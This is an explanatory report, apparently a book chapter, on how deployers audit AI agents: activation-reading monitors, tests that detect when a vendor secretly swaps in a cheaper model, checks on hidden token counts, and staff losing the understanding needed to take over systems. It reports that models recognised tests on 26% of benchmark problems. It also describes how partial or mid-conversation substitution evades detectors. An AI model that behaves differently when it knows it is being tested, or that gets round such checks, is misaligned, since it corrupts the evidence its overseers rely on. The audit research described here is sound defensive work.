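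A close match doesn't make every sentence in the description true. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the model researchers examine, so an auditor would need to confirm independently anything they suggest. The post also reports that on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test, which matters to anyone relying on test results. Lindsey thinks the loss of readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

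The kitchen shop can't use these tools on a rented model, because reading activations requires access to the running model. It could use them on an open-weight model running on its own hardware, if it found someone to train the pair of translating models.

### Which model answered, and on whose instructions

Model substitution means serving a customer a different model from the one they selected, without telling them. The shop's log then names the wrong model. Test results for the named model don't describe the one that refused the kettle claim, and rerunning March's complaints through the named model won't show what happened in March.

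Most of the documented cases involve resellers rather than the companies that develop the models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-weight model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45.8% of the 24 reseller endpoints (network addresses where customers reach a model) tested in that study failed an identity check. It also cites an earlier test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), which flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. Some of those hosts may have been honest, since a flag shows only that the answers differ from a reference.

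On some platforms, the customer doesn't choose the model. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, automatically picks one of OpenAI's models, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

An unannounced update causes a subtler problem, because the log still shows the correct model name after the model's behaviour has changed. If refusals rise in the second week of March, the auditor can't tell whether the cause was a change in the model or in customers' requests.

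Vendors may also add their own instructions to what the customer sends. These can contain valuable product design, and publishing them could help attackers, so the justification for secrecy is the same as for reasoning. But an auditor who finds that the agent departed from the shop's refund policy can't tell whether it misread the policy or followed an instruction from the vendor. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X. xAI and its staff blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

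A customer can sometimes detect added instructions from the token count on the bill. If the customer sends 300 tokens and the vendor reports receiving 325, then 25 tokens were added, though the customer can't tell from the count what they contain. Wang and colleagues compared token counts in this way for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and found that 44% departed from the model's official format. Some of these endpoints were inserting hidden instructions.

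### Why one answer cannot reveal a substitute

A dishonest host can send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sends 10%, about 20 of every 200 answers come from the substitute, and each of those may be good.

Suppose that 5% of the genuine model's answers have some odd feature, such as an unusual turn of phrase, and that 30% of the substitute's do. If the genuine model produces 180 of 200 answers and the substitute produces 20, about 9 of the genuine answers and 6 of the substitute's will be odd. Any one odd answer is therefore more likely to be genuine. The batch has about 15 odd answers in total. An honest host would average 10, but would still produce 15 or more about 8% of the time. With 2,000 answers, the expected totals would be 150 for this host and 100 for an honest one, and an honest host would almost never reach 150 by chance.

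In a two-sample test, the auditor sends the same questions to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then mixes the two sets, splits them at random and measures the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times, to see how large a difference chance can produce. If the original difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

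An outside test can show that a model's output differs from what was expected without showing why. Honest hosts set the randomness of the model's wording, discourage repetition to varying degrees, compress the model to save memory and add standard instructions, usually without documenting any of this. Testers who ignore these choices will wrongly accuse honest hosts of swapping the model, but may miss real swaps if they allow for every such choice.

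### Testing open-weight models for partial substitution

Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies address this trade-off in *API-TAIL* (2026). Their method requires the claimed model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, so that the auditor can run the model and calculate how surprising each word of an answer would be to it. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

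The auditor next adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, by picking the single temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero overall. If the vendor has changed only the temperature, the scores tend to shift together, so this adjustment largely removes the shift, while answers from another model still stand out. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3.

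The auditor sets a threshold for such answers by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts. In one setting it was 5, so six odd answers in 200 would raise a flag.

The researchers tried this on 26 ordinary honest endpoints serving two open-weight models. The worst false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and nearly all the endpoints were well under 1%. At 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method caught the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, adjusted to allow for the same honest configurations, caught none on the short answers where the researchers compared them. Detection depended heavily on what the substitute was, as these results for endpoints claiming to serve Qwen3.8-27B show:

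| Substitute for 10% of answers | Caught, short answers | Caught, longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

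Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the outside host's figures to 62% and 93%. For the previous release on the developer's platform, detection rose to 71% on short answers but stayed at zero on longer ones. This gap is a problem because an older release of the same model is a natural substitute for a host to use.

Honest differences in configuration can also cause false alarms. The method flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on longer ones, even though its operator had openly documented that it added its own instructions. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the honest configurations, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Repeated audits also make a false alarm more likely. At the worst rate of 6.9%, an honest host that faced an independent audit every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false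 accusation in a year.

An audit takes a few minutes of computing and its requests cost under 16 cents, so price isn't an obstacle. But it also requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT, on which most commercial agents run.

### Comparing which tools an agent picks

Wang and colleagues test what a model does instead of what it writes. This method suits agents because some services return only the chosen action, and because a few added instructions change a model's wording much more easily than its choice of tool.

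In each trial, the model gets a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would all do the job. Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools. The genuine model might pick three calendar tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the endpoint picks them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18. Wang and colleagues pose each of 20 tasks 50 times, with the tools in random order. They then combine the distances and judge the total by random re-splitting. The 1,000 requests typically cost less than a dollar.

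The test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 open-weight models, and never reported a difference between a model and itself. Wang and colleagues also tried it with added instructions, giving each of five models a blank instruction, a short one and a longer customer-service prompt. It raised one false alarm in 15 trials (7%). The three text-based tests they ran for comparison raised ten (67%), eight (53%) and three (20%). The test that raised ten flagged three of the five models as different when the only change was a single blank space. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and the difference between one false alarm and three could easily be due to chance.

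This method is much weaker against partial substitution. In tests on two pairs of closed OpenAI models, it missed the substitute both times when half the answers came from the genuine model. A host that replaced only 10% of answers would very probably pass. On OpenRouter, the method accepted seven of nine endpoints and rejected two, but nobody outside the hosting companies knows which verdicts were right. The method also can't show why an endpoint differs. One of the two it rejected had added a hidden prompt large enough to change the choice of tools.

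For closed models, the trusted reference is the developer's official endpoint. Customers can check a reseller against it, and nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter all passed. But if the kitchen shop buys directly from the developer, it has no independent reference. It can save this month's answers and compare them with next month's, but it can't show that the saved answers came from the right model.

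### Long conversations

Most tests use short, new conversations, but a refund case may run to a dozen messages, and a model switched in partway through can be harder to detect. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing another model's conversation picks up the other model's style. A classifier recognised Anthropic's cheaper Haiku model in place of Sonnet 87% of the time when Haiku had written the conversation from the start, but only 54% of the time when Haiku took over from Sonnet partway through. Hosts have a reason to switch late, because each request resends the whole conversation, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn dialogues, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by more than half.

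Long conversations can also make a test report that a vendor has swapped models when it hasn't. Tian asked models for random numbers, since each model favours certain numbers, and compared the answers with ones from fresh conversations. This test wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, in all of them.

Tian's solution is to give the reference the same history. The auditor sends the actual conversation to the official model several times and ranks the suspect reply among the official ones by how typical it looks. With four official replies, an honest reply has a one-in-five chance of ranking last, so a single last place doesn't prove substitution. The chance of an honest host's replies ranking last on four separate turns is one in 625. In tests on two closed models, this method wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of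 substitutes after four turns, and it cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. The auditor needs access to the official model and must match the host's settings. In the shop's case, the auditor would also have to send customers' messages to the official endpoint, further disclosing personal data.

### Watching for unannounced updates

An auditor who only wants to know whether something changed can use a much cheaper test. Along with each token, some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at that point, expressed as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and asked for one token. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests, compared that with the average for the next 24, and reported a change only when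 the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual variation. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at the prices they used, compared with $146 for a test based on full answers.

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, so open weights don't guarantee stability when someone else hosts the model. The researchers found no suspected changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

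The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it could miss a change in the length of a host's answers, because such a change need not affect the first token. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities the method needs. Hosts can also make the test more expensive, intentionally or not, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

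When an outside test works, it tells an auditor the date the endpoint changed. If the endpoint changed on 11 March and glassware refusals rose on 12 March, the shop knows which cases to rerun and can ask its vendor a specific question.

### Checking the count of hidden tokens

Customers who pay for hidden reasoning tokens have to trust the vendor's count. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a way to check the count without revealing the text. The vendor uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint. It hashes the fingerprints, repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and gives that final hash to the auditor. This commits the vendor to a fixed list of tokens, because altering any token would alter the final hash. The auditor then requests a random sample of fingerprints and checks that they lead to the same final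 hash.

A vendor could pad the list with filler before committing to it, so a small model also scores how closely the sampled passages relate to one another and to the answer. In experiments, the full check caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts. As with substitution, small amounts of cheating were the hardest to detect, and the check caught only 40.1% of inflated counts when forged tokens made up 10% of the total.

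Unlike the other tests, this one depends on the vendor's cooperation to produce the fingerprints. It also requires an auditor whom both sides trust. It can't show whether the model needed to reason for so long, because a vendor could instruct it to take as many steps as possible and every token would still be real.

### What vendors publish

Customers who can't test a product may look for the vendor's own safety results. Staufer and colleagues searched for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They checked eight safety and evaluation fields for each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240. Enterprise agents, the kind a business would use for refunds, had the largest gaps, with 66% of fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than on the underlying model. Without such a report,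 an auditor doesn't know which failures the vendor has already looked for.

Enterprise vendors mostly publish information about data security. HubSpot lists its compliance certificates and names the company that tested Breeze's security by trying to break in, but doesn't give the test's methods or results. The certificates may reassure a shop that strangers can't read its customers' addresses, but they aren't evidence that the agent applies a refund policy correctly.

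The products vary just as widely in how much of an agent's work customers can see. Ten of the 30 showed detailed records of the agent's actions along with its reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer hit a limit. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer could inspect individual runs.

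An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information, and the vendor may still have done testing. A large customer might get more information under a confidentiality agreement. The vendors had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Model developers report more, but their results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman looked for five measures of how well reasoning text supports monitoring, including the text's readability and faithfulness and the share of harmful actions that monitors miss. At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported each measure, but no company had reported all five, and the companies used different tests. Most of the results come from the developers' private evaluations, which outsiders can't repeat.

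Broader disclosure has declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores model developers out of 100 on what they reveal about training, testing and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which added new questions and companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But scores also fell for several companies that were already in the index, with drops ranging from 2 points at Amazon and 5 at Anthropic to 14 at OpenAI and 29 at Meta. Some stopped publishing information they had published before.

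Much of what the index covers, such as the sources of training data, would hardly help someone auditing a refund. The index is more useful as a sign of how much vendors choose to keep secret. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers who ask for information can get it. But vendors that disclose more about their models don't necessarily disclose more about their agents, and Staufer and colleagues found the most empty fields among enterprise agents.

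## How staff lose the understanding needed to take a system over

If the vendor won't explain why its agent has started refusing more claims, the kitchen shop has to work it out from its own records, and it needs somebody who knows how refunds are supposed to work to do that. The shop also needs that person when a new manager takes over, when a regulator asks questions, or when it wants to drop the agent.

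Comprehension debt is the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to change it safely. Some authors, including Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), call it cognitive debt. Their paper, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviews 76 blog posts, articles and discussions, mostly by working programmers. The paper measures the gap against what the work requires, so nobody needs to understand everything. It considers teams as well as individuals, because a hole in one person's knowledge does little harm as long as a colleague can fill it. Programmers have always copied code they only half understood, and Tavantzis and colleagues accept that the problem is old, but AI makes it grow faster and on a larger scale.

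### How the gap grows

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of another 80. One interviewee had submitted perhaps 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up" reading them. Teams accept the code anyway because it works. A third interviewee said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt they had to carry on.

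When the code breaks, developers who can't follow it ask an agent to find and fix the fault, then run the old tests to see whether anything else has broken. The fix adds more code that nobody has read. Interviewees also complained that agents add new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and leave obsolete versions in place.

Lyu and colleagues describe teams that knew they were putting off understanding their code. Many of the accounts that Tavantzis and colleagues collected describe a gap in understanding that grew unnoticed while the code worked. An unnoticed gap is worse, since a team that knows about a gap can at least set aside a week to read the code.

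Three quarters of Lyu's interviewees worked for big technology companies, and all of them build agents, so they probably delegate more than most. But the experience isn't confined to such firms. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards, though the figure doesn't show how often this happens. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers at work and found that their understanding depended on whether they had written the code or it followed the team's shared conventions, and that seniority made little difference.

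The gap in understanding becomes hard to close when people leave, because much of what a team knows about its system is not written down. One of Lyu's interviewees would ask the original developer why a piece of code looked odd, and pointed out that the model has no way to do this. The remaining staff also lose that option once the developer has left.

The same thing could happen to a business procedure. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses a refund to a customer whose order came in two parcels. The manager tells the agent to fix this, the agent adds a rule to its own instructions, and the next customer with a split order gets a refund. After a year of such fixes, the instructions contain 140 rules, and the manager has read about 30 of them. Few customers complain, which reassures the manager just as passing tests reassure a programmer. By then, the clerks who used to deal with split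 orders have found other jobs.

Nearly all the evidence concerns software, so any estimate of how quickly this would happen in a refunds department is a guess. There are some signs that it could happen there. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two round tables held in 2026, where researchers and engineers described organisations handing parts of their workflows to agents without analysing the effect on the rest. Latif and colleagues cite a study of 238 files of reusable instructions for agents. Over 99% had at least one flaw, with an average of 10.5 per file, and people rarely corrected the early flaws. Plain English is easier to read than code, which should help the shop. But a programmer can usually run tests to find errors, while the shop may never learn that it wrongly refused a refund if the customer simply shops elsewhere next time.

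### Skill that fades without practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by practising it, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. The operator then has to step in when something unusual has happened and the job is hardest. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but later generations would not have done so. The refund agent may likewise be supervised first by a clerk who has handled thousands of complaints and later by someone who has never handled one.

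This is a loss of general skill. To take over a system successfully, staff need both that skill and knowledge of the particular system. An experienced clerk who joins the shop from elsewhere can spot a dubious complaint but doesn't know why the policy treats glassware differently.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps with the work. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar programming library, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. They finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, and that time difference could be due to chance. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults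 in code, which is the skill a person needs when an agent's work goes wrong.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where participants asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking for themselves, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. Participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been keener to learn.

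Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such work, describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mainly to those who had asked it for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Using an agent that does the whole job is more like asking for a solution than a hint, so the less favourable results are probably the better guide to how agents affect staff.

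### What people know about code they didn't write

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of comprehension debt. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, using a ready-made version of the third, and asked participants to find them without help. They had hidden the experiment's purpose so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

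| | Own code | Code written with AI | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were 20% faster in their own code and found 11% more errors, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The figures for the unseen program aren't exactly comparable because it had five errors and the others had four.

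The AI cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, while the search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed one error in five in the AI-assisted code, compared with about one in nine in their own. Those who copied most from the task description and from the AI's answers did worst. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called the result "a problem for my future self."

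Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Because they looked for the errors in the same session, the experiment can't show how much of this advantage would remain after six months, when people have forgotten much of their own code too.

Smaller studies that Oertel and colleagues summarise found less evidence that AI help reduces understanding. Alakmeh and colleagues saw no major difference in comprehension among 21 developers, although those who let the AI lead struggled to explain their work. Qiao and colleagues found that an assistant helped 15 people work on an existing program without improving their understanding of it. With so few participants, either study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a study of 54 students, Balepur and colleagues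 found that those who had built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who had used a chatbot. This suggests that people retain less as the AI does more.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a handover experiment. One group of developers added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. Then 75 new developers extended the resulting code without AI. They worked at about the same speed and produced code of about the same quality whichever version they inherited. The experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one, but it is still decent evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is much harder for a stranger to take over. Because the new developers worked alone, the experiment did not test whether the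 original developers could have answered their questions.

### From one-page programs to large systems

All of these experiments used small tasks. Each of Oertel's programs was a single method, a self-contained block of code. In a large system, a developer also has to know how hundreds of parts affect one another and which oddities are the result of accidents years ago. That knowledge takes longer than an afternoon to learn or to lose. A gap of 8.5 points on a single method might add up across a large system, or it might hardly matter because no developer ever understood more than a small part of the system.

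The AI tools were also weaker than today's. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, a model from the same year, and Oertel and colleagues used a mid-sized open-weight model with its reasoning switched off. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could change the result in either direction, because people who don't have to correct the AI learn less from it, but a better model may also write code closer to what they expected.

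The column for unseen code may be the best guide to how well people understand what current agents produce. In Oertel's experiment, people wrote prompts, pasted in answers and fixed what didn't work, which left them knowing the program much better than one written by a stranger. Someone who gives an agent a one-line request and comes back four hours later has done almost none of this, so their knowledge is probably closer to the 66.9% column than to the 80% one, though none of these experiments tested this.

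### When output doubles and reverts don't

If staff were losing their understanding of their systems, more of their changes should go wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, where the technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The average number of proposed changes rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often.

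This is the best evidence that comprehension debt does little harm, at least for the first ten months. It covers nearly 200,000 changes at a real company and is hard to reconcile with the more alarming interviews.

People at the company were reading a smaller share of the code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

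A revert shows that somebody noticed a problem and undid the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Reverts also can't show whether anyone could explain the code, and the company never had to find out, because it kept both its agents and many of its experienced staff. The results for old code are less encouraging. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. Unwritten reasons are likely to matter most in old code, but that code also used older technology, and the study can't separate the two effects.

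### AI as the reader of old systems

AI can also reduce comprehension debt. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or to guide their review. Borg and colleagues cite a survey of 669 users of an IBM coding assistant, who used it mainly to understand code rather than write it. Roychoudhury and colleagues report that agents can infer tests and precise specifications from a system's code, documents and fault reports, and that developers increasingly rely on AI to work out what a design was for.

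By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, 404 Media reported that month in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. The work used to take volunteer teams years. Games suit AI agents because a program can automatically check the rebuilt version against the original, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). If agents can do this without documentation or help from the original developers, losing a system's manual matters much less than it used to.

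The shop could use a similar check. It could have an AI rewrite the refund rules, run last year's complaints through the old and new versions, and compare the decisions. That would recover what the system does, but the reasons are harder to recover. Suppose the instructions excuse customers from sending a photograph if the broken item is glass. An AI could find this exception in seconds and confirm that the agent applies it. It couldn't tell from the instructions whether the shop made the exception because its glass supplier pays for breakages or because a former manager was tired of blurry pictures. If the supplier's contract has since ended, the shop is losing money on every broken glass. If asked, the AI would probably offer a plausible reason for the exception, but nobody left at the shop would know whether it was right.

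Agents may make it easier to keep a record of reasons, though. If the manager asked for the glassware exception in a written message, the shop can store that message with the rule. Engineers at the round tables said they were taking more care to keep instructions, specifications and records of agents' work with the code.

One of Lyu's interviewees would stop trying to understand the code. In what Lyu and colleagues call regenerative software, the organisation keeps the specifications and tests, and has an AI rewrite the program whenever it needs a new version. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 67.1% rated this idea effective, compared with 53.9% for handing repairs back to AI. It usefully reduces how much people have to understand, but somebody still has to know whether the specification is right, because if it includes the glassware exception, each new version of the program will too.

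### Whether rented understanding counts

If nobody at the shop can explain the 140 refund rules, but the agent can explain any of them in a few seconds, it isn't obvious that the shop has lost anything. Small businesses have always paid outsiders to understand things for them. The shop's accountant probably knows more about its tax position than the owner does, and few people would find that alarming. The definition that Tavantzis and colleagues use requires the relevant knowledge to be available to a team when the work requires it, and an agent that answers questions all day seems to provide that.

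This argument is mostly right for daily work but weaker for a handover, because the shop may need to take the system over when the agent is unavailable, such as during a long outage or after the vendor has discontinued the product. The vendor may also update the model, as Lyu's interviewees had found, so an explanation from March may not match the one the shop gets in June.

The shop also needs to tell a good explanation from a bad one. If the agent misinterpreted the supplier's contract when it wrote the glassware rule, it may repeat the mistake when it explains the rule. Accountants can be wrong too, but they work to published standards, and another accountant can check the books. Another developer's model could give the shop a second opinion on its rules, but nobody recorded the reason for the glassware rule, so both models' explanations would be guesses.

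A reasonable test is whether the shop would keep the understanding if it lost the vendor, and whether anyone on the staff could catch an error in it. The shop would keep any explanations, tests and reasons saved in its own files. It would lose the ability to get new questions answered, unless it could run an open-weight model itself or bring in another vendor's, both of which have their own costs. Neither option would give the shop a person who can catch errors. It probably needs more than one such person, though not forty, since people resign.

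### How to test a handover

The closest existing design is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose for companies that develop AI. An auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence, in a session that might last ninety minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work adequately. If nobody can, the company must pause any release that depends on the work. When an expert leaves an important system, the people who build on their work would have about two months to regain the understanding.

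This is a proposal without a trial behind it, and it tests only whether people can explain a system. Someone might describe the refund process perfectly and still be unable to repair it. A handover test should therefore give a new team a copy of the system and set it practical tasks as well:

| Task | What the new team does at the shop | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Says why the agent refused ten past claims, and what the rules behind the refusals are for | Time taken, and share of answers that former clerks or saved records confirm |
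| Change | Adds a rule for a new product without altering other decisions | Time until the change works, and number of old cases that now come out wrong |
| Recover | Gets refunds working again after the testers cut a connection and plant faulty rules | Time until correct refunds resume, and share of planted faults found |

An organisation should test one team with the original agent and a comparable team without it, because performance with AI is a poor guide to performance without it. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, fewer than their results with the AI had suggested. Those who had never asked solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so the comparison doesn't prove that the AI made them worse.

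A shop can test where its understanding of refunds lies by having two new teams learn to run them, one with the agent and one without. If the team with the agent takes two days and the other takes three, most of the understanding is in the shop's files and its people. If the second team takes six weeks, most of it is in the agent, and the shop should ask whether it could survive six weeks without refunds. A third team using another vendor's model would show how much of the delay comes from losing this particular agent. The shop also needs a baseline from before it used agents, because a new team might have needed a month to learn the system when clerks ran it.

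An organisation with hundreds of systems can test a random sample of them. If a fraction f of the systems have nobody who understands them, the chance that n tests find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that a chance of at least 90% takes nine tests if a quarter of the systems are in this state, and 45 if one in twenty is. Random testing therefore takes many tests when few systems are affected, so it makes sense to start with systems whose experts have recently left or whose changes nobody reviews.

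The best time to run the test is before the last experienced clerks leave, because they can tell the testers whether the new team knows the right reason for the glassware exception, and write that reason down if the team doesn't.

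## What it costs to move automated work to another vendor

Moving refunds to another vendor may be expensive even if the kitchen shop's staff still understand how refunds work. Some switching costs come from learning the new vendor's tools, as Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), their survey of the economics. Staff who have mastered both vendors' tools can go back to the old vendor without retraining. Other costs, such as those of exporting data and running two systems side by side, recur with every move. Vendors can also create switching costs by contract, for instance through a loyalty rebate that departing customers lose.

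### What has to move

The refund agent relies on more than a model. It may have skills, which are stored procedures it can call up when needed, such as a page on orders that arrive in two parcels. It may also run on a fine-tuned model, one given extra training on the shop's own cases.

| Component | What the shop can copy | What may fail with another vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Its own text, but rarely the vendor's additions | Wording that suits one model's habits |
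| Test suite | Past complaints and the correct decisions | Very little |
| Skills | Text and code | Workarounds for one model's weaknesses, and code that needs particular software |
| Stored memory | Whatever the platform lets it export | The format, and the rules for what to recall |
| Fine-tuned model | The training examples, but the trained parameters only if the vendor releases them | The extra training, which works only with a compatible base model |
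| Connectors | Its own code, but not the platform's | Connections built for one harness |
| Permissions | A list of what the agent may do | Limits that were safe for the old agent but are too loose for the new one |
| Staff habits | Nothing | Knowing which mistakes to expect |

Copying files takes minutes, but checking whether a new model applies 140 refund rules the same way as the old one takes much longer. A good test suite saves most of that time. If a shop has 2,000 past complaints with decisions its staff have confirmed, it can run them through the new agent and read only the ones that come out differently. If 3% do, that leaves 60 cases to read. Without such tests, the shop will learn about the differences when customers report them.

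When an organisation changes vendors, it is easy to overlook the habits staff have formed around the present agent. A manager who knows that this agent is too generous about scratched pans will read those cases closely, but the next agent will make different mistakes.

### Moves that the vendor forces

A deployer that stays with its vendor still has to change models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software libraries, which a company can keep using after their developer stops maintaining them. Once a vendor shuts down a model, every request to it fails. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on a single day in October 2026. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Trackers cited in the paper report that model lifespans have shortened from 18–24 months to 6–12 months.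 Vendors also retire other layers of the stack, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it shut down its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, after a year's notice.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes the work of replacing a model that is being retired at a company with many products built on LLMs. A replacement may do badly only because the instructions suit its predecessor, so engineers ideally adapt the instructions to each candidate before comparing the candidates. They have to do this for every affected product before the shutdown date.

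Practice and testing make these moves much faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at the software firm Tursio took a couple of months. Its engineers then settled on a routine in which they run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite only the instructions that caused failures, repeat until every test passes, and finally check the customers' existing workload. This reduced the job to a couple of weeks, even with people doing the rewriting, which an AI model could now do.

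Forced moves can also make it easier to leave a vendor. If the shop has to retest everything in October anyway, it can run a rival's model through the same tests for little more. The only remaining deterrent is the extra cost of switching, such as the cost of replacing connectors and exporting memory.

### What a vendor can charge a customer who would struggle to leave

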